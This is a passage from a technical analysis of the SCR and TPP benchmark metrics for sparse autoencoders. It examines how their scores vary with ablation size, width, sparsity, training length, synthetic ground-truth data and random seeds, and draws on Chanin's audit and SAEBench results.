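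TPP tests for side effects more strictly than SCR, at least on the classes it includes. SCR measures a single biased probe, so it would miss damage to any concept that this probe doesn't use. With five classes, TPP checks each ablation against four other probes. It also penalizes damage that a practical user might not mind. For example, after the tester deliberately removes the evidence for dentistry, an attorney probe may start to mistake dentists for attorneys.

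## What the scores say about how concepts are spread over latents

If ten latents captured a whole concept, deleting 500 would remove little more of it than deleting ten. The most direct published evidence on completeness is therefore how a score changes as N, the number of latents deleted, grows. In his audit, Chanin ran both tests five times on each of four public SAEs and reported the average scores for seven values of N.

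### Scores by ablation set size

Two of the four are Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents ("16k") and one with about 65,000 ("65k"). The other two have about 32,000 latents each, one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model.

| Test | SAE | N = 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Gemma 16k | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
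| SCR | Gemma 65k | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| SCR | GPT-2 small | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| SCR | Llama | 0.045 | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| TPP | Gemma 16k | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| TPP | Gemma 65k | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |
| TPP | GPT-2 small | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.147 | 0.337 |
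| TPP | Llama | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.127 |

TPP rises with each increase in N. Between N = 10 and N = 500, it grows almost fourteenfold on the 65k SAE and elevenfold on the 16k SAE. SCR rises sooner and then levels off or falls. By N = 10, it reaches 48% of its peak on the 65k SAE, where it peaks at N = 100, and 70% on the 16k SAE, where it peaks at N = 50.

The simplest reading is that ten latents hold only part of each concept, and that gender and sentiment, which SCR removes, are more concentrated than the professions and product categories in TPP. This is plausible for gender, which text expresses largely through pronouns and first names. TPP scores can also be higher at N = 10. The Matryoshka SAE at layer 21 in the previous section averages 0.202 over its two datasets, several times the score of any SAE in this table, though the difference in layer may account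 for some of the gap.

Poor isolation would explain the fall in SCR at large N. Latents lower in the ranking hold less of the unwanted attribute, and deleting them is more likely to remove evidence the probe needs. The 16k SAE has an L0 of about 125, so N = 500 is about four times the number of latents active on a typical token.

If separate latents carried gender and profession, deleting enough gender latents should close most of the accuracy gap. On these four SAEs, the ablation closes at most 41% of the gap, even at its peak. Some of the shortfall may come from gender information in the reconstruction error, or from biased probes that had learned too little about the wanted attribute, so the height of the peak may reflect more than how well the latents separate gender from profession.

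### Other explanations for the curves

A TPP score can grow much faster than the amount of the concept removed, because accuracy changes only when a probe's output crosses its threshold. Suppose a dentist probe's output averages 1.5 on texts about dentists and −1.5 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Half of the test texts are about dentists, and the deleted latents fire only on those.

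| Share of the output gap removed | Average output on dentists | Accuracy | Intended damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 99.9% | 0 |
| One sixth | 1.0 | 98.8% | 0.011 |
| One third | 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.079 |
| Half | 0 | 74.9% | 0.249 |
| Two thirds | −0.5 | 57.9% | 0.420 |
| All | −1.5 | 50.0% | 0.499 |

In this invented case, with no unintended damage, a score of 0.025 means that the deleted latents held about 23% of the gap, and a score of 0.345 means that they held about 58%. The fourteenfold rise in the score on the 65k SAE could thus come from removing only two and a half times as much of the gap. Ten latents might hold a quarter of a concept and still give a TPP score close to zero.

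SCR responds earlier because the biased probe is wrong on many biographies where gender and profession conflict. Many of those outputs may lie close to the probe's threshold, so deleting the first few latents corrects some answers. The SCR and TPP curves may therefore differ in shape because of how the tests are scored, and the difference is weak evidence that gender is more concentrated than profession.

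A tester could avoid the threshold's effect in TPP by measuring the output gap itself. Dividing the sum of the deleted latents' attribution scores by the original gap gives the share of the probe's signal in the top N latents. Plotting this share against N would show how concentrated the signal is.

Zeroing latents can also shift a probe's average output more as N grows, which could cause part of the fall in SCR after the peak even if the latents were well isolated. Each SCR score for the Gemma SAEs is an average over eight pairs of classes. If the pairs peak at different values of N, the average curve would be lower and flatter than the curve for any single pair.

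Chanin's control experiments also rule out the explanation that deleting any ten latents would produce the effect seen at N = 10. When he shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k SAE, SCR at N = 10 on the biographies fell from 0.208 to −0.002, and a random SAE with the same L0 also scored −0.002. He ran these controls only at N = 10, so they do not cover the part of the curve where SCR falls. In a separate experiment on artificial data, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, so a higher score doesn't always mean cleaner latents.

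### Wider SAEs

Wider SAEs usually do worse on SCR when N stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, averaging over those with an L0 between 40 and 200. SCR fell as width grew for most designs, but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. In the Gemma Scope collection, which goes up to about a million latents, both SCR and TPP got worse at larger widths on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

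Over the same range of widths, wider SAEs also had better reconstruction, and a language model could predict more accurately where their individual latents fire. So the latents of a wider SAE tend to be easier to describe individually, but ablating a fixed number of them removes less of a concept.

The budget alone could explain this, since 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. Karvonen and colleagues considered this and compared the 16k and 65k widths at every N from 5 to 500. They write that designs without a hierarchy still got worse at the larger width. But the caption of the figure with these results lists the standard ReLU design, which has no hierarchy, as improving with width alongside Matryoshka. ReLU SAEs had the lowest SCR scores of all, so they may have had more room to improve.

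Comparing two widths at equal N, even for many values of N, does not fully control for the budget. Chanin's figures for the two Gemma Scope SAEs show why:

| Comparison | Gemma 16k | Gemma 65k |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of latents (20 and 20) | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| Same share of the SAE (5 and 20) | 0.215 | 0.263 |
| Each at its best N (50 and 100) | 0.410 | 0.364 |

The wider SAE does worse than the narrower one when both use 20 latents, but better when both use the same share of their latents. The comparison at 20 suits someone who has to read the latents and can only read that many. Giving each SAE as many latents as it needs is the most informative test of isolation, and the wider SAE is then only slightly behind. At equal N, it is ahead from N = 100 upwards, contrary to the general pattern that Karvonen and colleagues describe. But this is one pair of SAEs, and they may differ in L0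 as well as in width.

SAEBench trained SAEs of every width on the same 500 million tokens of text, so the wider SAEs had no extra training data for latents that fire on something rare. Some of the decline with width may come from undertrained latents.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Karvonen and colleagues hypothesize that feature splitting determines how SCR changes with width. If a wider SAE divides gender among more latents, the top 20 cover less of it. They also mention feature absorption as a possible cause.

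The Matryoshka results fit either explanation. In the version that Chanin trained, the smallest of the nested groups has only 2,048 of the 32,768 latents, too few to cover every special case, so it has to represent general concepts. Its latents also have to activate on female nurses, because a "female nurse" latent outside the group is unavailable when the group reconstructs alone. This is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that absorption worsened with width for every design they tested except Matryoshka, where the change was minor.

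Absorption alone cannot determine how SCR scores change with width. Absorption also worsened with width in ReLU SAEs, but their SCR scores improved from 16k to 65k latents, according to the caption.

Splitting and absorption should affect the curve of scores against N differently:

| | Splitting into clean, narrow latents | Absorption into mixed latents |
|---|---|---|
| At small N | Lower score | Lower score |
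| N at the peak | Higher | Little change, or higher |
| Height of the peak | Unchanged | Lower |
| Reason | All the gender latents can be deleted without harming profession | Deleting the last gender signal also deletes evidence for profession |

The 65k Gemma Scope SAE needs two to two and a half times as many latents as the 16k SAE to come close to its scores. The 65k SAE scores 0.263 at N = 20 and 0.349 at N = 50, while the 16k SAE scores 0.287 at N = 10 and 0.363 at N = 20. Making the SAE four times wider thus seems to have spread the removable part of the unwanted attribute over roughly twice as many latents. The 65k SAE's peak score is also 0.046 lower, which splitting the attribute into clean latents would not explain. Only seven values of N were tested, so the true peaks may lie between them.

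Tracing the latents would be a better test. A researcher could take the gender latents of a narrow SAE and find latents with similar decoder directions in a wider SAE trained on the same activations. Deleting all of these wider-SAE latents should restore the score if the problem is splitting. If it is absorption, old errors should remain or new ones appear on biographies where a mixed latent such as "female nurse" fires. A researcher could also compare SAEs that have the same design, width and L0 but different absorption scores, and see whether those with less absorption do better on SCR.

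### Ensembles

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines eight SAEs by either naive bagging or boosting, which is close to a deliberate experiment on splitting. In naive bagging, the eight SAEs differ only in their random starting weights, and the ensemble averages their outputs. In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones, and the ensemble sums their outputs. Either way, the result is equivalent to a single SAE that contains the latents of all eight.

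They compared the ensembles with one of the original SAEs and with an "expanded" SAE that has as many latents as the whole ensemble. The SCR scores below, for N = 20, are averages over the four biography pairs, calculated from their results for each pair.

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.022 | 0.493 |
| Expanded | 0.028 | 0.587 |
| Naive bagging | 0.011 | 0.648 |
| Boosting | 0.038 | 0.667 |

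On Pythia-70M, bagging halved the score. Gadgil and colleagues think that the ensemble contains more than 20 similar latents for gender, so deleting 20 leaves the rest in place. The arithmetic supports this, because bagging averages the outputs of eight SAEs and each latent therefore contributes an eighth of what it did before. If all eight had learned the same gender latents, deleting the top 20 from the ensemble would have the same effect as deleting two and a half from a single SAE. Completeness within 20 latents would be much worse, even though each latent was as clean as before.

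Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because on Pythia-160M bagging raised the average score from 0.493 to 0.648, with a gain on every pair. Perhaps 20 latents were already too many to delete from the single SAE on this model, and spreading the deletion over weaker copies did less harm to the profession concept. If so, the single SAE should score higher at N = 2 or N = 5 than at N = 20, which would be easy to check.

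Boosting beat the single SAE on every pair on both models, and it beat the expanded SAE on every pair except the attorney and teacher pair on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored highest on three of the four pairs, though some scores on that model were negative. The later SAEs in a boosted ensemble are trained on what the first one failed to reconstruct, so they may provide latents for gender information that was previously in the error, where ablation could not reach it. If so, a single SAE's low SCR score is partly due to concepts it missed, not only to concepts it spread over too many latents. But bagging scored nearly as high on Pythia-160M while reducing the error far less than boosting did, so this explanation also calls for caution.

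The Pythia-70M scores are a poor basis for any conclusion about isolation. All four are below 0.04, so deleting 20 latents hardly helped the biased probe in any of these SAEs. The best SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tested on that model in 2024 scored at least 0.68.

### Sparsity

SCR and TPP scores peak at different values of L0, the number of latents active at once. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100 for the TopK and JumpReLU designs. In SAEBench, SCR again did best at moderate values, but TPP did best at an L0 above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use.

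Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to combine several concepts in each one, which harms disentanglement. Consistent with this, absorption also decreased at higher L0. But SCR depends on separating two attributes of the same text, so combining concepts should lower SCR scores at least as much as TPP scores. SCR scores, however, are not highest at high L0.

Zeroing latents shifts a probe's outputs, which could explain the difference because this shift can raise a TPP score but usually lowers an SCR score. A latent that fires on almost every text affects the probe's output on almost every text, so zeroing 20 such latents can shift the outputs a lot.

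This explanation fits the relatively good TPP result of the dense, untrained SAE in 2024, but nobody has tested it in the work described here. One test would be to adjust each probe's threshold after the ablation, and another would be to set latents to their average activation instead of zero. If the preference for a high L0 then disappeared, that preference would not be evidence of how well dense SAEs isolate concepts.

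### Model size

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR at an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on the metrics where their advantage was clearest, including SCR. On Pythia-160M, there was no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model probably represents professions and demographic attributes less robustly, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma.

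That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but it limits what the Matryoshka result shows about isolation. A design that keeps general concepts in general latents can help only if the model has such concepts. The difference could also come from the biased probes, which lean towards different attributes on different models, or from the SAE layer, which is 8 for Pythia-160M and 12 for Gemma-2-2B.

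The effect of width may also depend on the model. In the ensemble experiments, the expanded SAE had eight times as many latents as the single SAE and a higher average SCR score at the same N on both Pythia models, which is the opposite of the usual trend on Gemma-2-2B. But width may not explain the whole difference, because Gadgil and colleagues matched the expanded SAE's L0 to that of the boosted ensemble, so the expanded and single SAEs also differed in sparsity.

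Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models need a larger N, and the SAEs in Chanin's table fit this finding. At N = 500, the GPT-2 small SAE reaches a TPP score of 0.337. The Llama SAE has about the same number of latents but reaches only 0.127, and its SCR score is still rising at that N. A larger model may divide a profession among more directions, or its probes may use more kinds of evidence and so be harder to disable. The two SAEs also come from different collections and training setups, so the table alone is not enough to attribute the gap to model size.

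## Whether the scores track the quality of the autoencoder

A score is useful for comparing SAEs only if better SAEs tend to get higher scores. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers check this indirectly. A score should rise as an SAE trains and fall when someone deliberately breaks the SAE. On artificial data with known features, it should rank SAEs by how well they recovered those features.

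### The 2024 checks

When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the tests, they followed 12 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, six TopK and six standard, through a training run of 200 million tokens. They computed the scores at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of the run, deleting up to 50 latents each time.

On average, both scores rose during training. SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens, or 10% of the run. On TPP, the TopK SAEs had reached 80% of their final score by then, while the standard SAEs took 31% of the run to reach 80% of theirs.

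Less reassuringly, the dense, untrained SAE mentioned earlier did relatively well on TPP without the language-model judge. The researchers recommended treating both scores only as additional evidence within a broader set of evaluations, and monitoring them during training as a sanity check.

Karvonen and colleagues later tracked some of the SAEBench SAEs over 500 million tokens of training. On many of the suite's metrics, the SAEs made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that.

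### Longer training runs

Chanin trained SAEs for much longer in his 2026 audit. He is one of SAEBench's authors and helped implement its absorption metric. The audit omits this metric because it diagnoses one specific failure.

Chanin's main training experiment used four SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Two were Matryoshka SAEs. The other two used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active per token on average across a batch. One SAE of each design had an average of 50 active latents per token (k = 50) and the other had 100. He saved 28 checkpoints of each SAE and fitted a straight line to its scores from checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens. The slopes below are changes in score per billion tokens.

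| N | TPP: BatchTopK, k = 50 | TPP: BatchTopK, k = 100 | TPP: Matryoshka, k = 50 | TPP: Matryoshka, k = 100 | SCR: BatchTopK, k = 50 | SCR: BatchTopK, k = 100 | SCR: Matryoshka, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.039 | +0.016 | +0.037 | +0.019 | −0.040 | −0.019 | −0.009 |
| 5 | +0.057 | +0.048 | +0.025 | +0.054 | −0.028 | −0.030 | +0.022 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 | −0.065 | −0.033 | +0.005 |
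| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 | −0.065 | −0.070 | +0.008 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.077 | −0.066 | −0.025 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.083 | −0.103 | −0.046 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 | −0.038 | −0.060 | −0.066 |

TPP improves with training on all four SAEs up to N = 10 and declines on all four from N = 50. SCR also declines on all four from N = 50, including the Matryoshka SAE with k = 100. At N = 10, SCR declines on the two BatchTopK SAEs only. (The audit's summary for practitioners gives "3/4 variants" for SCR without stating an N, which matches neither of these counts.)

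The declines are large enough to matter. A slope of −0.065 lowers the score by about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, while the average SCR scores at N = 10 for the four public SAEs in the audit ranged only from 0.12 to 0.29.

These four runs used one random seed each. A second experiment used 12 Matryoshka SAEs trained for 300 million tokens, with three seeds per variant. It showed the same pattern, in which TPP rose at small N and fell at large N, and SCR fell at large N.

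These results and the 2024 checks can both be right. Of the five checkpoints in 2024, only the last came after 100 million tokens, where Chanin's slopes begin. Between 100 and 200 million tokens, even the steepest slope in the table would lower a score by only 0.01. If an SAE's SCR score were 0.34 after 20 million tokens and 0.40 after 200 million, and then fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, the 2024 check would show only the rise, with 85% of the 200-million-token score reached by 20 million. By 1.5 billion tokens, the score would be about 0.32, lower than it was after 20 million. The experiments also differed in layer, SAE design and probe training, so nobody has shown this full curve on a single SAE under the 2024 settings.

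The same point counts against Chanin's own claim that the decline at N = 500 implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and he excluded the untrained checkpoint from all his training analyses, so the slopes show only that an SAE's score can fall after it has already learned a great deal.

The test could also be correct to show a decline, if the SAEs really did get worse at separating concepts. That seems unlikely as a general explanation, because reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and one of the RAVEL scores all improved on every SAE in the same runs. RAVEL is the most relevant of these because it also tests whether editing latents can change one attribute and leave others alone.

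The possibility that the SAEs really got worse is harder to dismiss for SCR at N = 10, because scores declined for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, which are the least prone to feature absorption. If longer training increases absorption in BatchTopK SAEs, that increase could explain part of the decline. Running SAEBench's absorption metric on the saved checkpoints would test this.

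### Artificial data with known features

To compare scores with true quality, Chanin used a synthetic benchmark that he had helped to create. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator that produces artificial activations from 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each activation is

$$x = b + \sum_j c_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $c_j$ is its strength (zero when the feature is absent), and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are present in a typical activation.

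The generator imitates several properties of language. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees in which a feature can appear only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent never appear together.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are also assumed to have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin assumes that an SAE of this size learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features.

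His main measure of true quality is GT-MCC. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the $m$ pairs:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_i \cdot f_j|$$

Both directions have length 1, so a perfect match has a similarity of 1. Suppose one latent has similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 with two features, and another latent has similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 with the same features. Pairing the first latent with its closest feature gives an average of 0.4. The other pairing gives the higher average, 0.6, so the GT-MCC is 0.6.

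GT-MCC depends only on decoder directions. A second metric, GT-F1, measures whether each latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present. As L0 rises, GT-MCC rises slowly or levels off, while GT-F1 falls on four of the five designs Chanin tested, because latents start to fire when their feature is absent.

He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 levels each. He also built a "perfect oracle", an SAE whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 true features and which reads their strengths without error. The oracle's GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1, whereas the trained SAEs have a GT-MCC between 0.56 and 0.79.

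The synthetic version of SCR replaces profession and gender with two features from different trees. Either one may be a combination, such as "feature 12 or feature 123". Only pairs that occur together often enough are usable, which left 9, 11 and 12 pairs in three repetitions. For TPP, the classes are four features with the same parent, like four related professions. The test uses 30 such groups of features the SAE should represent and, as a negative control, 30 groups of rarer features.

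### Correlations with true quality

Chanin ranked the 35 SAEs by each score and by true quality, then compared the rankings. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which are +1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Test | Measure of quality | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | GT-MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR | GT-F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
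| TPP, common features | GT-MCC | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, common features | GT-F1 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | GT-MCC | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | GT-F1 | −0.03 | +0.36 | +0.25 |

At N = 10, SCR ranks the SAEs moderately well, but the perfect oracle scores below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. By N = 50, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC is negative (−0.31), and at N = 500 better SAEs clearly tend to score lower.

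TPP shows the opposite pattern, with no relation to GT-MCC at N = 10 and a fairly strong one at N = 500, though the audit's plots for TPP at larger N cover only 15 of the 35 SAEs. The control result is also troubling, because TPP tracks GT-MCC more closely on features the SAE is not supposed to hold than on features it is supposed to hold. Chanin suspects that the TPP score reflects some mixing between common and rare features.

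A simpler explanation for the strong negative correlation between TPP and GT-F1 may be that L0 affects them in opposite ways. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on real models, TPP gives higher scores to SAEs with a high L0. The synthetic version may do the same, whereas GT-F1 mostly falls as L0 rises.

For comparison, sparse probing on single common features correlated with GT-MCC at +0.49 to +0.76, depending on how many latents the probe could use.

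Changing N doesn't fix either test. At N = 10, TPP improves with training but doesn't track true quality, while at N = 500 it tracks true quality but declines with training. SCR at N = 10 tracks true quality but declines with training on two SAEs, and at N = 500 it fails both checks. However, the same N is a larger intervention in the synthetic setting, where deleting 500 latents removes 12% of an SAE, compared with only 1.5% in the training experiment.

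### Why a better SAE could score lower

Chanin doesn't explain why SCR reverses at large N. The following two explanations are inferences from how the test works, and nobody has tested them on his SAEs.

One is that a large N forces a good SAE to delete latents that have nothing to do with the unwanted attribute. Take the earlier SCR example in which profession adds ±1 to the biased probe's output, gender adds ±1.2, and individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5. Compare two SAEs with 4,096 latents each. SAE A keeps each attribute in one latent, while SAE B spreads each over 40 equal latents. Suppose the ranking puts all gender latents first and the rest in random order, and ignore any shift in the probe's threshold for now. The average SCR scores would be:

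| | N = 10 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE A: one latent per attribute | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SAE B: 40 latents per attribute | 0.38 | 0.95 |

At N = 500, SAE A loses 499 more latents than the one that needs to be deleted. There is about a 12% chance that these include its only profession latent, which would leave the probe with no profession signal. SAE B loses about 11% of its profession signal, which hardly affects accuracy. Its redundancy protects it from the extra deletions, so SAE B gets the higher score even though it is the worse SAE.

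This can't explain the oracle's poor rank at N = 10, where a random choice of nine extra latents would almost never include the wrong one, but the probe's threshold could. In the synthetic data, an attribute is either present or absent, and no latent represents its absence. Suppose the wanted feature adds 1 to the probe's output and the unwanted one adds 1.2. The probe was trained only on examples with both features or neither, so its threshold is halfway between 0 and 2.2, which amounts to an offset of −1.1. If the output is positive after this offset, the wanted feature is classified as present.

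| Unwanted feature | Both present | Only wanted | Only unwanted | Neither | Accuracy | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 50% | 0 |
| Half removed | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Wholly removed | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 50% | 0 |
| Set to its mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 1 |

Zeroing the whole feature lowers the probe's output on every example that has it, but the offset was fitted with the feature present and does not change. The probe therefore classifies every example as "absent", and its accuracy returns to its starting value. An SAE that removes only half of the feature scores better than one that removes all of it.

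If this happens in Chanin's experiment, it would explain the oracle's rank and could also contribute to the reversal. At small N, a better SAE would remove more of the unwanted feature and score higher. At large N, the better SAEs would have removed too much, while the worse ones would be in the favourable middle range. The last row suggests testing this by setting the deleted latents to their mean or refitting the offset after the ablation. Either change should move the oracle to the top of the ranking if this explanation is right.

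The effect is probably weaker on biographies, because an SAE can have latents for both men and women, and deleting both kinds shifts the outputs less. Neither explanation accounts for why TPP's correlation with GT-MCC rises with N.

### Probe settings and other synthetic models

How well SCR works depends partly on how the biased probe was trained. Chanin reran the test at N = 10 with four batch sizes, using one repetition of the task and all 39 synthetic SAEs (35 trained, three deliberately broken and the oracle).

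| Batch size | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with GT-MCC | +0.72 | +0.79 | +0.70 | +0.54 |
| Correlation with GT-F1 | +0.65 | +0.70 | +0.61 | +0.49 |

SAEBench's default batch size of 16 does best on both measures. The differences between 8, 16 and 32 are too small to be meaningful, because the choice of tasks affects the results more. Over three repetitions at batch size 16, the average correlation with GT-MCC was +0.64, so the two repetitions outside this table must have averaged about +0.57. The drop at 64 is larger and more likely to be real. Raising the batch size to save time may make the score less valid.

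Chanin also generated three variants of the synthetic data and trained five new SAEs on each. Feature strengths varied more in the first variant. Features occurred half as often in the second and one and a half times as often in the third. All the figures are correlations with GT-MCC at N = 10.

| Synthetic data | SCR, trained SAEs only | SCR, with oracle and broken SAEs | TPP, with oracle and broken SAEs |
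|---|---|---|---|
| Original (35 trained SAEs) | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| More variable strengths (5) | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.75 |
| Features half as frequent (5) | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent (5) | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.77 |

The swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is one of Chanin's main arguments against SCR. He writes that noise from the choice of tasks cannot explain it, but in his discussion of limitations he concedes that the figures reflect both that noise and real differences between the variants.

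Another reason for caution is that there are only five SAEs. With five, a correlation of +0.90 means the ranking is perfect except for one swapped pair of neighbours. If SCR ranked the SAEs at random, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and two such correlations would differ by 1.0 or more roughly one time in six. The swing suggests that SCR may fail under reasonable changes to the data, but it doesn't establish how often.

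The last column is more favorable to TPP than the audit's text suggests. TPP scores had almost no correlation with quality on the original data, but the correlation was at least +0.65 on all three variants. Including the oracle and the broken SAEs makes a high correlation easier to get, since these extreme cases make up four of the nine SAEs in each group. Still, TPP's failure at N = 10 may be specific to the original synthetic data.

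### Deliberately broken SAEs

The clearest evidence for both tests comes from Chanin's two broken versions of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE. One has a shuffled decoder, and the other has random weights and the same L0. All figures are averages over three repetitions, with N = 10 for SCR and TPP.

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
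| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |

SCR and TPP fall to about zero with either random weights or a shuffled decoder, though noise makes the TPP result less certain. The last three metrics depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder does not change them. An SAE with a shuffled decoder is useless for editing a model, because switching off its "gender" latent would subtract an unrelated direction. With random weights, both kinds of sparse probing still score about 0.74, which a careless reader could mistake for the score of a weak but working SAE.

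Chanin's random SAE had an ordinary L0 and scored close to zero on TPP, whereas the dense, untrained SAE from 2024 did well. Random directions alone therefore don't produce a good TPP score, at least at N = 10. Density seems to explain the 2024 result, as Karvonen and colleagues suspected.

SCR's best-known result, that Matryoshka SAEs score highest on Gemma-2-2B, also agrees with the synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the same design recovers the true features in that data best, despite poor reconstruction. They present the agreement with SAEBench as evidence that their synthetic data is realistic, so counting it as strong evidence for SCR as well would be circular.

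A test that detects a broken SAE may still fail to rank two working ones. Researchers mostly use the scores to compare published designs, which differ from each other far less than the controls differ from the intact SAE.

### The advice to avoid both tests

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case is strongest at large N, where SCR declined with training on every SAE and ranked the synthetic SAEs backwards. The case is weaker at small N, where each test passed one of the two main checks and failed the other. At N = 20, which SAEBench uses for its main results, TPP still rose with training on three of the four SAEs, and SCR fell on the same two SAEs as at N = 10. Noise between repeated runs also counts against TPP, particularly at small N.

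Chanin states most of the audit's limits. The training experiments use one language model, and all the synthetic data comes from one kind of generator. That generator represents every feature as a direction, which may not be accurate for a real model. In the synthetic SCR, the unwanted attribute is one feature or a choice between two, whereas gender in a biography shows up in pronouns, names and many other words. Ablating ten latents may be too much in the synthetic case and too little in the real one, so the N at which SCR reverses can't be carried over to SAEBench.

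Chanin suggests replacing SCR and TPP with the reconstruction metrics, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Of these, only the reconstruction metrics and RAVEL depend on the decoder, and only RAVEL tests whether editing latents changes one concept without changing others. He could not validate RAVEL on synthetic data because it needs a real language model, and SAEBench's version has prompts only for Gemma-2-2B. For SAEs on any other model, the recommended metrics therefore don't test how deleting a concept's latents affects that concept.

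## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose two SAEs score 0.17 and 0.20 on SCR. The gap may reflect a real difference between them, but rerunning the test with another random seed would change both scores, and so would retraining the SAEs. Interpreting the gap requires estimating how much the scores vary for each of these reasons.

### Testing the same SAE five times

To measure reseed noise, Chanin ran both tests five times on each of the four public SAEs in the earlier table of scores by N. He changed only the random seed, and he turned off the caching of activations so that no run could reuse data from an earlier one. Any spread in the scores therefore comes from the test and not from the SAE. These are the standard deviations of the five scores:

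| SAE | SCR, N = 10 | SCR, N = 50 | SCR, N = 500 | TPP, N = 10 | TPP, N = 50 | TPP, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 65k | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 16k | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Llama | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

At N = 10, the standard deviation is 3–5% of the average SCR score, but 14–39% of the average TPP score. The relative noise is larger for TPP mainly because its scores at small N are close to zero. On the two Gemma SAEs, TPP's noise is highest around N = 50 to 100 and then falls. By N = 500, many of the target probes are probably near chance whatever the seed.

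Published scores rarely show this noise. Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic, so repeating a run with the same seed should give the same score. But that doesn't show how much the score would change with a different seed.

### A threshold for two single runs

Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation of a score over seeds. If two SAEs are equally good and each is run once with an independent seed, the difference between their scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is known, their scores would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time.

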